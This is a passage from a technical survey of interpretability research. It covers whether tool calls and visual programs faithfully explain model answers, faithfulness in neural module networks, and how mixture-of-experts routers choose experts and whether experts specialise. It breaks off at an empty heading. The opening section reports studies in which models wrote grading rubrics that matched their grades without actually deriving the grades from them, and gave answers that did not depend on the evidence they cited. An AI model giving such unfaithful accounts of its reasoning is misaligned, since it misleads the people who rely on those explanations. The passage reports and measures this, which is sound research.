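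### Is inspectable code a real gain?

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested what changes when a tool takes over the last step of a computation. They chose tasks in which an intermediate structure fully determines the answer. In one of them, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking the items of a rubric as true or false and adding up the points. Suppose it marks two items as true, worth 3 and 2 points, and gives a grade of 5. The researchers change the second item to false and ask again. If the model really computes the grade from the rubric, it should now answer 3. They measured

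gap = share consistent before the edit − share consistent both before and after

Without a tool, the gap averaged about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. The models often wrote a rubric that agreed with their grade but did not base the grade on it. When they passed the rubric to a tool that did the addition, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. Some small models still failed to pass the rubric correctly, and Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points on the chemistry task.

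Part of this improvement comes from the scoring. In the version with a tool, the tool's result counts as the model's answer, so the test checks only whether the model passed the edited rubric to the tool. It leaves out the step where the models in Xu and colleagues' study failed, which was writing something else after receiving the correct result. It also doesn't explain how a model marked the rubric in the first place.

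The gain is still considerable when the tool is ordinary code, because the code and its arguments give a complete and faithful explanation of the result. Anyone can also rerun the code with other inputs to predict what the tool will return. No method for reading a network's activations offers that. The advantage disappears if the tool is a trained network, as it can be in programs made of trained modules.

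How far the explanation extends depends on whether software or the model produces the final answer. If software copies the tool's result straight to the user, as Somov and colleagues' scoring in effect assumes, the code explains everything from the arguments onwards. If the model writes the answer, we have to compare it with the log. A match doesn't show that the answer depends on the tool if the model could have worked it out alone. To test that, we have to run the model again with a different tool result and check whether the answer changes.

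The code does not show where the arguments came from. In the March orders example, the database counted correctly, but it counted the wrong orders because the model had put the wrong date column in the query.

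## Networks assembled from named modules

A program can call trained networks as well as ordinary software. A log then records each network's input and output, but a reader still has to assume that each network does what its name suggests. Researchers tested that assumption on neural module networks years before language models began calling tools. A neural module network answers a question by connecting small trained networks, with names such as "find" and "count", in an arrangement derived from the question.

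### From a question to a network

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, introduced the design for questions about images. A grammar parser reduces "What color is the truck?" to color(truck), and fixed rules turn that into a network:

classify[color](attend[truck])

The attend module scores every position in the image, producing a heatmap that should be high where there is a truck. The classify module takes the heatmap and the image and assigns a probability to each possible colour. Other modules shift a heatmap ("above"), merge two heatmaps ("and") or turn a heatmap into a number. Each question gets its own network, but every question about trucks uses the same attend[truck] weights.

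Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules together on images, questions and answers, without directly instructing attend[truck] to find trucks. They describe the modules' labels as "a notational convenience", and expected each module to specialise because it has to work in many different networks. On artificial images of coloured shapes, the system answered 90.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for an earlier design and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. The evidence that individual modules did what their labels suggest, however, came from looking at examples.

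For questions about photographs, part of the answer came from outside the modules. The system averaged the modules' prediction with that of a separate network that processed the wording of the question. This network could learn, for instance, that "brown" is a good guess for the colour of a bear. The modules alone scored 42.7% and the full system 54.8%. An earlier model that received only the question scored 48.8%, which is higher than the modules alone, even though they used the image.

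### "All the dogs are black"

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested the modules systematically. One of their examples is the sentence "All the dogs are black", which becomes

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

If the image contains one black dog and one brown dog, the find module should select both and filter should keep the black one. The counts are then 2 and 1, so the program returns "false".

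In an example like this, a basic network gave the right answer although find had missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that find had taken over filter's function. That can't be the whole explanation, because if find selects only the black dog and the other modules work as named, both counts are 1 and the network would wrongly answer "true". They report that filter's output was also incorrect, and neither error could be detected from the final answer.

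To measure such failures, they used a dataset in which a model must decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and modules such as find and filter give each box a probability. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. A proposed box matches an expert's box if their overlap is more than half of the total area they cover, and a module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. Then

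precision = selected boxes that match / all selected boxes

recall = experts' boxes that the module found / all experts' boxes

F₁ = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If there are two dogs and the `find` module selects one of them and a bush, precision, recall and F₁ are all 0.5. Subramanian and colleagues use these scores to measure what they call module-wise faithfulness. They supplied programs derived from people's breakdowns of the sentences, so parsing errors can't explain much of the failure.

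The measure checks whether a module's outputs are correct, which is slightly different from checking whether the module does the job in its name. The find module, for example, scored 0.71 on dogs but only 0.05 on safety pins. It may still be an object finder that works poorly on some objects.

### How one module absorbs another's work

Consider count(filter[black](find[dogs])) and an image of three dogs, two of them black. The modules can reach the correct count in at least three ways.

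| Output of find | Output of filter | Output of count |
|---|---|---|
| All three dogs | The two black dogs | 2 |
| The two black dogs | The same two dogs | 2 |
| Meaningless boxes | Meaningless boxes | 2, worked out from the image features |

Training rewards only the final answer, so all three get the same reward. Only the first matches the program.

The second is possible because attention adds context to each word's vector, so even if find receives only the vector for "dogs", that vector can indicate that the sentence is about black dogs. The third requires a count module that has access to the image. The most flexible version did:

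count = F₂(Norm(F₁(Σ pᵢvᵢ)))

Here pᵢ is the probability of box i, vᵢ is a vector describing the box's contents, and F₁ and F₂ are small trained networks. In one case, the `find` module gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, but the `count` module still returned the correct number, three.

### The remedies and their costs

The table shows how accuracy and faithfulness changed with each remedy. LXMERT, the pretrained network the modules were built on, scored 71.7% without the modules.

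| Version | Accuracy (%) | Overall F₁ | F₁ for find | F₁ for filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Simple sum | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph count, words without context | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph count, find and filter pretrained | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Graph count, both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
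| Best possible with the proposed boxes | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

*A less expressive count module* can't do the other modules' work. The simplest version adds up the probabilities of the boxes, so it is right only when they sum to the correct count. But it counts overlapping boxes twice, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as an object that isn't there. Using it lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. The graph count learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes, with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the image features. It was as faithful as the simple sum and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

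*Supervising the intermediate outputs* means training the find and filter modules on the correct boxes as well as the correct answers. Subramanian and colleagues pretrained the modules this way on another dataset. Accuracy stayed at 69.6%, but someone had to label the objects in that dataset.

*Removing sentence context* means computing the vector for a word such as "dogs" without the other words in the sentence. In one image, find[llamas] selected no llamas until the context was removed, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas weren't eating. It then selected the right boxes. When this was the only remedy used with the graph count, it lowered the score by 2.3 points.

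Together, the remedies raised F₁ from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Subramanian and colleagues call the loss minimal, which seems fair, but the F₁ is still only about half the maximum score possible with the proposed boxes. The size of the gain also depends on the scoring method. Under three alternatives, the flexible version scored between 0.11 and 0.39 and the best version between 0.38 and 0.62.

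The researchers ran similar tests on questions about written passages, with 215 annotated examples. Here a module spreads its probability over the words of the passage, and the score is

score = − Σ log(probability given to each correct span)

Lower scores are better, but the absolute values are hard to interpret because the probabilities must add up to one. With five correct spans, even a perfect module can't score below 5 · log 5, or about 8.0. The scores are still useful for comparing versions on the same questions.

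| Version for text | Answer quality (F₁, %) | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No example programs, with a direct-answer module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example programs, without that module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Example programs and supervised outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Same, without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

The direct-answer module could select an answer straight from the passage, skipping the other steps. Removing it made the other modules more faithful but lowered the score by 2.7 points. Supervising module outputs with labels generated by simple rules improved both faithfulness and the score. Removing the sorting and comparison modules made both worse. Without them, for example, find[touchdown] had to pick out the longest touchdown when the question asked for it, instead of returning all of them.

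The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with new combinations. In three tests on images, the more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. On text, the researchers trained a network on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising module outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3, though the extra training labels may have helped directly as well as through greater faithfulness.

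### Programs that call pretrained vision models

Joint training allowed modules to take on each other's jobs, and systems from 2022 onwards largely avoided it. In these systems, a language model wrote a program that used existing vision models as modules, which were not retrained for the task. In *Visual Programming* (2022), an interpreter runs such a program line by line and compiles the inputs and outputs of every step into a visual record.

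In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) had a code-writing model produce ordinary Python. In one example, the program divides muffins fairly among children by detecting 8 muffins and 2 children and calculating 8 // 2 = 4. They cited the earlier problem of unfaithful modules and wrote that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction".

This is largely true for the kind of failure found in 2020. To count black cats, a ViperGPT program calls a detector with the word "cat", keeps the detections that match "black", and takes the length of the list. The detector never receives the word "black", and Python's length function has no access to the image, so neither can do the filtering step's work.

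But the program can also pass a question to BLIP-2, a vision-language model that can answer many questions about images on its own. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, tested how much ViperGPT depended on BLIP-2. Surís and colleagues had chosen a different set of modules for each task. When Khandelwal and colleagues made all the modules available for every task, ViperGPT's average advantage over BLIP-2 fell from 8.7% to −0.8%. With BLIP-2 as the only module, ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance on open questions and reached 122% on multiple-choice ones. Such a program may have several readable lines even though most of the visual reasoning happens inside one network.

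The system kept 84% of its performance on open questions after BLIP-2 was removed, which Khandelwal and colleagues take as evidence that other modules can compensate. That figure comes from a lenient score in which a language model judges the answers. Under the benchmarks' own scoring rules, the average fell by about half, from 45.7 to 22.4.

The program does not explain the answer when another model produces it. *PropTest* (2024) notes that these systems have a fallback vision-language model, which can answer when the code fails.

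### Do such programs explain their answers?

*Fact* (2024) argues that a program that produces the correct answer "guarantees the fidelity of its reasoning process". The code is a faithful record of what the computer ran, but the reasoning it records can still be bad. In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked experienced programmers to grade 100 programs that had produced correct answers. The programmers rated 77% of them fully correct. The paper's abstract gives a higher error rate, with 33% of correct answers coming from incorrect programs.

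Their remedy is to test each program on new images. A language model writes image descriptions and the expected answer for each, an image generator creates the images, and the system picks the candidate program that passes the most tests. The share of fully correct programs rose to 86%, though annotators found only 75% of the tests correct.

Logically correct code can also give a wrong answer, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *CobraVPS*. One reason is that detectors can make mistakes. In *No Labels, No Problem*, Marsili and Gkioxari (2025) observed one labelling baseball caps as helmets. They improved the program writer and the detector separately, so readers can tell which component was limiting performance.

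| Accuracy on (%) | Original system | Better program writer | Better writer and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional questions (Omni3D-Bench) | 37.5 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| Robotics scenes (RoboSpatial) | 60.5 | 61.8 | 69.5 |
| Counting (CountBenchQA) | 68.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |

Better programs improved accuracy on three-dimensional questions, and a better detector improved counting. Some of the gain on three-dimensional questions may come from practice, because half of the program writer's training questions were from the same benchmark, though without answers. Even so, it is much harder to trace gains to particular parts of a network when those parts were trained together.

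More recent systems weaken the separation again, because a single vision-language model receives the image, writes code to crop or enlarge it, looks at the result and gives the answer. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, checked whether the crops contained the object in question. When the model DeepEyes answered correctly, at least one of its crops contained the object in 57% of cases. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figure was 43%. In the remaining cases, the models could still answer correctly because they had the full image or could guess from the wording of the options. The code accurately describes the crop, but the answer may not depend on that crop.

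Hou and colleagues blame training that rewards only final answers, which also caused the trouble in 2020. Their solution is similar too. They added a reward for crops that contain useful evidence, and their model used tools faithfully about 1.3 to 2 times as often as most of the others. Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, this also raised average scores from 51.2 to 54.2 on reasoning and from 67.5 to 69.7 on perception. The faithfulness result is less impressive than it seems because the training reward and the test use nearly the same criterion.

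Checking intermediate outputs without labels remains difficult. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) points out that a program can run successfully while misidentifying objects. In its method, the program converts an image into a list of objects and their positions, and a new image is drawn from that list and compared with the original. A missing or misplaced object should appear as a difference between the images, even if the final answer happens to be right.

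## How a router chooses experts

Anyone can read a visual program's code to see which module runs, whereas in a mixture-of-experts model a router chooses the experts separately for every token in every layer. The router is usually a single matrix, so how it chooses is simple enough to work out by hand.

### From scores to weights

Let x be a token's vector as it enters a layer with N experts. The router has one trained vector rᵢ for each expert, and the expert's score is

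zᵢ = rᵢ · x

Only the k experts with the highest scores run. In the version that Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, describe, a softmax over the selected scores turns them into weights, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs:

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where j runs over the selected experts

y = Σ wᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the top two run. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The layer adds 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x) to the residual stream. Some models instead apply the softmax to all four scores and keep the top two results without rescaling them, which here gives weights of 0.64 and 0.24.

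The cut-off is abrupt. If the third expert's score were 0.99, a rise of 0.02 would put it ahead of the second, and 27% of the weight would move to a different network.

The share of experts that run, k/N, is the routing sparsity. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of the 32 experts in each layer, which still allows 35,960 combinations per layer. The open model OLMoE runs 8 of 64. The largest models use an even smaller share of their parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a Pro version that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, or about 3%.

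DeepSeek-V4 also has shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's choices. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they hold knowledge all tokens need, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. Some models have no shared experts, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, which runs 8 of 128 experts and leaves common abilities to form among the routed ones. When a model has shared experts, the routing record doesn't show what they contributed.

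### Keeping the load even

Without some correction, routing tends to collapse. The experts that run most often get the most training, improve fastest and attract still more tokens, until a few do nearly all the work. Uneven use also slows the hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips and the busiest chip holds up the rest. The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss:

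balance loss = N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of assignments that expert i receives in a batch of text, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. If four experts share the work equally, every f and P is 0.25 and the loss is 1. If one expert receives every token, with an average probability of 0.7, the loss is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8.

Most training software calculated the load-balancing loss within a micro-batch, the few texts that one group of processors handles at a time. If those texts are all computer code, the loss pushes the router to spread code tokens evenly across every expert. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, counted assignments over the whole batch instead. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 48.1 to 54.3.

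Using whole batches also made experts favour particular subjects. With micro-batches, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code, mathematics or literature, whereas with whole batches many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The cause was the variety of the text, since a random sample from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch, gave nearly the full improvement in prediction. How much experts divide by subject therefore depends partly on whether the training software uses micro-batches or more varied samples.

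A second remedy leaves the loss alone. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, gave each expert a bias that affects whether it runs but not how much weight its output gets. After each training step, the bias goes down slightly if the expert was busier than average and up if it was less busy:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of expert i)

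If the second expert has a bias of −0.6 and the third a bias of +0.6, the earlier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 2, 0.4, 0.6 and −1, so the first and third experts run. Their weights still come from their original scores, 2 and 0, and are 0.88 and 0.12. In a model with a billion parameters, using biases reduced the busiest expert's load from 72% above average to 4% above, and the model predicted text slightly better.

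DeepSeek-V4 uses this method together with a weak balance loss. The method makes routing decisions harder to explain. In the example, the third expert ran partly because it had been used too little in training, which has nothing to do with the token.

### The case for less superposition

Sparse routing could plausibly reduce the overlap between concepts inside a model. Superposition works because few concepts are present at once. A mixture of experts can also exploit this by storing concepts in different experts and running only the ones it needs. Concepts in separate experts can't interfere with each other inside those experts, so there is less need for superposition.

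Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in a toy model. The input is a list of numbers, each standing for one feature and usually zero. An expert with fewer dimensions than there are features has to compress the list and then rebuild it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature has a direction in W, with a length near 1 if the expert represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the squared lengths and dividing by the number of dimensions m gives

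features per dimension = ‖W‖² / m

Five fully represented features in two dimensions give a value of 2.5, and any value above 1 means superposition. For a mixture of experts, the measure is an average over the experts, weighted by how often each one runs.

The main comparison used 100 features and 20 dimensions, either all in one dense model or split among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The number of features per dimension was highest in the dense model and fell as the number of experts rose. A smaller example with three experts showed the mechanism. Features within the same expert still overlapped, but features in different experts didn't interfere with each other.

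The mixtures were tidier partly because they left features out. They tended to represent about as many features as they had dimensions, while the dense model represented more and reconstructed the input more accurately at every level of sparsity. The gap narrowed with more experts, but this result does not fully support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that interpretability may come "without sacrificing performance". In another experiment, with ordinary starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature that was free of superposition.

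Chaudhari and colleagues also show that a mixture of experts could, in principle, avoid superposition entirely, but their construction needs an expert for every possible combination of active features. With 100 features and five active at a time, it would need about 75 million experts. The toy model is also much more orderly than real models. Its features are synthetic and independent, it has no attention, and it often runs only one expert at a time, which divides the inputs more cleanly than running four or eight. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not carry over to large models.

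Routing may not become easier to explain even if each expert represents its features cleanly. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, point out that features interfere only with others in the same expert, so it is best to group features that rarely occur together. Chess openings and kidney diseases could share an expert with little interference. Each might have a clean direction inside the expert, but the expert would still process an odd mixture of texts.

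### Similar vectors get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing without mentioning subjects or concepts at all. If the router's vectors are the rows of a matrix P, a token with hidden state h (the vector that enters the router) has scores Ph. This is a linear map, so for two tokens

Ph₁ − Ph₂ = P(h₁ − h₂)

Tokens with nearly the same hidden state therefore get nearly the same scores. The paper makes this more precise by separating the directions in which hidden states vary most from all the others:

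‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

Π keeps the main directions and I − Π keeps the rest. The scores differ by at most the distance between the hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by the router's greatest sensitivity to those directions, plus a remainder that is usually small. If the sensitivity is 2, the distance 0.1 and the remainder 0.01, the scores differ by at most 0.21. In the four-expert example, the second and third scores are 1 apart, so the same two experts would run for both tokens.

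The bound doesn't work in reverse, because different hidden states can produce the same scores. Ahrac and colleagues trained a model with 64 experts per layer and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. In each such layer, a hidden state can change in at least 960 independent directions without affecting any expert's score. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that similar hidden states are "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the bound supports only "sufficient".

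Their measurements show the same asymmetry. In 16 web texts, at the middle layer of five pretrained models, tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, while tokens with different hidden states had either similar or different scores. The pattern was much the same for whole texts. A web text and a mathematics text usually had less similar hidden states than two texts from the same collection, which is enough to explain why some experts seem to specialize in a subject.

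However, the router can still choose different experts when the scores are similar. Keeping only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048 left the top-ranked expert mostly unchanged, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The scores of lower-ranked experts are presumably close together, so small differences can reorder them.

Ahrac and colleagues describe how training shapes the router's vectors. When a token trains an expert, it changes both the expert's input weights and its router vector along the direction of the token's hidden state. Over time, the router vector becomes a rough summary of the tokens its expert has processed. To test this, they replaced the trained router with a running average of the hidden states each expert had received. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.6%. Much of routing therefore consists of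 sending a token to the experts whose earlier tokens it most resembles.

### Why balancing cancels what tokens share

The hidden states in a layer often have a large component in common. Wang and colleagues write each one as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is the shared part and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. The scores then split into Pμ, which is the same for every token, and Pξᵢ. Take two experts, of which one runs, and suppose Pμ gives them scores of 3 and 0. One token's own part adds 0.5 and −0.5, and another's adds −0.5 and 0.5. The totals are 3.5 and −0.5 for the first token and 2.5 and 0.5 for the second, so both go to the first expert. If Pμ were 3 for both experts, the totals would be 3.5 and 2.5 for one token and 2.5 and 3.5 for the other, and the tokens would separate.

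A balance loss penalises the first arrangement and so pushes training towards the second, in which μ adds the same amount to every score. This changes neither the order of the scores nor their softmax, so the shared direction no longer affects the choice. Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss and small scores, and expect only a partial effect in real training, where the model also learns to predict text. They also suggest that this may explain the micro-batch problem. In a small batch of similar texts, the shared part includes whatever the texts have in common, such as all being code, and it keeps changing from one batch to the next.

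Evidence from finished models is consistent with this explanation but not decisive. In gpt-oss-20b, which is described as trained with a balance loss, hidden states grew more alike with depth, but the router's scores did not after layer 11, and the router responded only weakly to the direction the hidden states shared. Trinity-Mini, which was trained without a balance loss, did not show this suppression. However, its developers also used a different optimiser, and its hidden states did not grow more alike with depth.

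Ahrac and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training two models from the same starting weights with different balancing methods. The average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with a balance loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with biases alone, depending on the layer. They conclude that the loss erodes the differences between experts. That may be true, but a component shared by all the router vectors can raise their similarity without by itself changing which experts are chosen, because it adds the same amount to every score. The two models also predicted text almost equally well.

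### Three tests of whether routing makes sense to people

If routing followed meaning as people understand it, two solutions to the same problem should use mostly the same experts. Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. They then measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either. Two sets of eight that share six experts overlap by 6/10, or 60%.

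Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60%, as did solutions to different questions by the same model. Two attempts at the same question by the same model overlapped considerably more. Which model wrote a solution therefore mattered about as much as which problem it solved, perhaps because each model writes solutions in its own style. All the texts were mathematics, so the test doesn't rule out experts that favour mathematics in general.

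Another test compared routing on prompts with routing on responses, using three pairs of requests to an instruction-tuned model, Ling-mini. One pair, for example, asked for the same concept explained in plain language and in mathematical language. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. In the responses, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing on the prompts didn't indicate which pairs would diverge. Three pairs on one model is a small sample, but the result is plausible because the router works only on the tokens that exist so far. A study that records routing only on prompts can therefore miss most of what the experts do.

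In the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts. In the last two layers, the researchers kept only the 12 of 32 experts that a single handwritten paragraph used most, and the loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. But the discarded experts mattered a great deal when the researchers included the responses as well as the prompts.

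Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens because gpt-oss begins every response with the same few formatting tokens, which the deep layers are already preparing to output. Removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and the non-reasoning model ERNIE-4.5 didn't show it on ordinary inputs. Repeating the input up to 12 times made unrelated texts converge on the same experts in other models as well, but few real inputs are that repetitive. Near-identical routing in deep layers is therefore mostly specific to how gpt-oss processes prompts.

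### Is routing as hard to explain as hidden states?

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which remains an unsolved problem even for dense models. They add that it may be harder, because the router can send different hidden states to the same experts.

People usually want to know why a particular expert ran. Expert 5, for example, ran because the token's hidden state had a large component along r₅, the router's weight vector for that expert. This explanation is exact, and a researcher can confirm it by changing the component and watching the choice change. But it means little to anyone who doesn't know what the component represents. Finding that out is the ordinary problem of interpreting hidden states, and the usual methods, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, have the same difficulties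 here as elsewhere.

As a general claim, though, "at least as hard" is too strong, because the router uses only a small part of the hidden state. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, exploit the same linearity to split each hidden state exactly into a part that affects the scores and a part that cannot:

h = h_visible + h_blind, with P · h_blind = 0

In the middle layers of six models, the blind part held most of the information about the language and the token's identity and position. The visible part was more abstract. The researchers grouped tokens by their visible parts over nine layers, and ten tokens sampled from a group included 4.3 different ones on average, compared with 1.1 for groups based on the blind parts. Automated scoring rated nearly all the visible-part groups as interpretable. Someone explaining a single choice can ignore most of the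 hidden state, which should make the job easier. Routing is also coarser than the hidden state, because many hidden states lead to the same choice, but that doesn't necessarily make it harder to understand.

This simplification holds only within one layer. The blind part of the hidden state was the best predictor of which expert would rank first in the next layer, with 65 to 75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the visible part. Information the router cannot use in one layer therefore helps determine what it uses in the next, so an explanation that follows a token through the model soon needs the whole hidden state again.

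Under the geometric account, routing can still carry information about subject matter. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked individual neurons inside the experts by how much they contributed to the output. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58 to 74% between two samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, and by 15 to 24% between different domains. These neurons were spread over experts that also served other domains, but experts with a disproportionate share of a domain's neurons tended to receive more of its tokens. Part of that link comes from the measure itself, which counts a neuron more heavily if its expert runs often. Correcting for this lowered the typical correlation from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, depending on the model. The tendency is real but too weak to justify naming an expert after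 a subject.

In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns each token to experts based on the token's number in the vocabulary, regardless of context. Anyone with the formula can work out which experts will process the word "cat" without running the model. The formula doesn't depend on meaning, so the same expert may receive "cat", "Tuesday" and a closing bracket. What the expert has learned to do with these tokens is still unknown.

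## Whether individual experts have describable functions

Knowing exactly how a router works, as in the first layers of DeepSeek-V4, does not tell us what an expert does with the tokens it receives. Four studies from 2026 examined the experts themselves and reached different conclusions. All four include the open model OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts and runs eight per layer for each token, so their results are easier than usual to compare.

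### One neuron per concept

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, began with the neurons inside experts. If a neuron stands for a single concept, its activation alone should reveal whether the concept is present. If the concept is spread over many neurons, a probe needs several of them. The method called k-sparse probing tests this by letting a probe read only k neurons. For each neuron j, the researchers calculate

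aⱼ = | average activation with the concept − average activation without it |

and give the probe the k neurons with the largest differences. A neuron that averages 2.0 on superscripts and 0.1 on other tokens gets 1.9. They repeated this for values of k from 1 to 64 and scored each probe by F₁, the combination of precision and recall used earlier for module networks.

They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, including adverbs, numerators of fractions, function definitions in code, and words in capitals. Probes that used a single neuron often scored close to the maximum on experts but did much worse on dense layers. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. OLMoE also beat the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token, so the number of active parameters does not explain the result. Mixtral, which runs a quarter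 of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. This agrees with Chaudhari and colleagues' toy model, in which sparser routing reduced superposition.

The design favours the experts, though, because the score reported for a concept is the best one found anywhere in the model, and the best score tends to rise with the number of candidates, partly through luck. OLMo-7B has 32 candidate layers, while OLMoE has 1,024 candidate experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. The models with sparser routing also tend to have more experts, so the same bias could produce some of the trend with sparsity.

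Luck matters more when samples are small. The researchers collected 5,000 tokens per concept, half with the concept and half without, but tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If routing were even, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 312 tokens per concept, with 78 held out for testing. This filtering can also unbalance the two classes. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that labels every token positive gets an F₁ of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the balanced data used for dense models.

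Leaving out tokens that an expert never processes is reasonable, but it gives the neuron credit for some sorting that the router did. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, and they describe their comparison as one of upper bounds. The experiment provides fair evidence that, for most of these concepts, a mixture of experts has at least one neuron that identifies the concept with the router's help, but it provides much less evidence about a typical neuron.

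### One sentence per expert

Even if each of the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert had one clear meaning, the expert as a whole could still mix unrelated functions. Herbst and colleagues expected experts to be more coherent than that, because the router should send each expert related tokens, so they tried to describe whole experts.

The first step was to find text on which an expert is active. A high router weight shows only that the expert had a chance to contribute, so the researchers ranked text by the length of the vector that the expert added to the residual stream:

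impact = w · ‖E(x)‖

Here w is the router weight and E(x) is the expert's output. With a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 6, the impact is 3. They ran two million tokens through each model in pieces of 32 tokens and, for each expert, kept the 40 pieces with the highest peak impact.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash received 20 of those pieces, along with the three words that the expert promoted most at each peak according to the logit lens, and wrote one sentence describing the expert's role. In a separate step, Gemini received that sentence with 10 more of the 40 pieces and 10 pieces on which other experts in the same layer were active, and judged which pieces fitted the description.

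Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and most of the labels scored above 0.8. An early expert in OLMoE continues chemical names, such as after "amine" in "glutamine". Another works mostly on patents and legal documents, and one in the last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Qwen3 has an expert that responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. They conclude from such cases that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than whole subjects or particular tokens.

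The labels cover only a tiny part of what an expert does. On average, an OLMoE expert processes one token in eight, or 250,000 of the two million. Its label is based on 40 peaks, and the test draws its positive examples from the same 40. A high score therefore means that the expert's strongest contributions have something recognisable in common, but the test leaves out the other 99.98% of the expert's tokens.

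In one of the failures that the researchers analysed, an expert in OLMoE's last layer promotes verbs after words such as "can" and "to", but Gemini noticed "defeat" and "prevail" among the examples and labelled it as an expert in verbs of achievement. All the pieces that matched the label were correct, but the label covered only one in ten of those it should have, which gives an F₁ of 0.18. Gemini described another expert as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 examples. The rest included the beginnings of "jungle" and "Nissen", file paths and web addresses. That expert may have one function, completing a word or string from its first letters, or it may have several.

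### The trigger-target test

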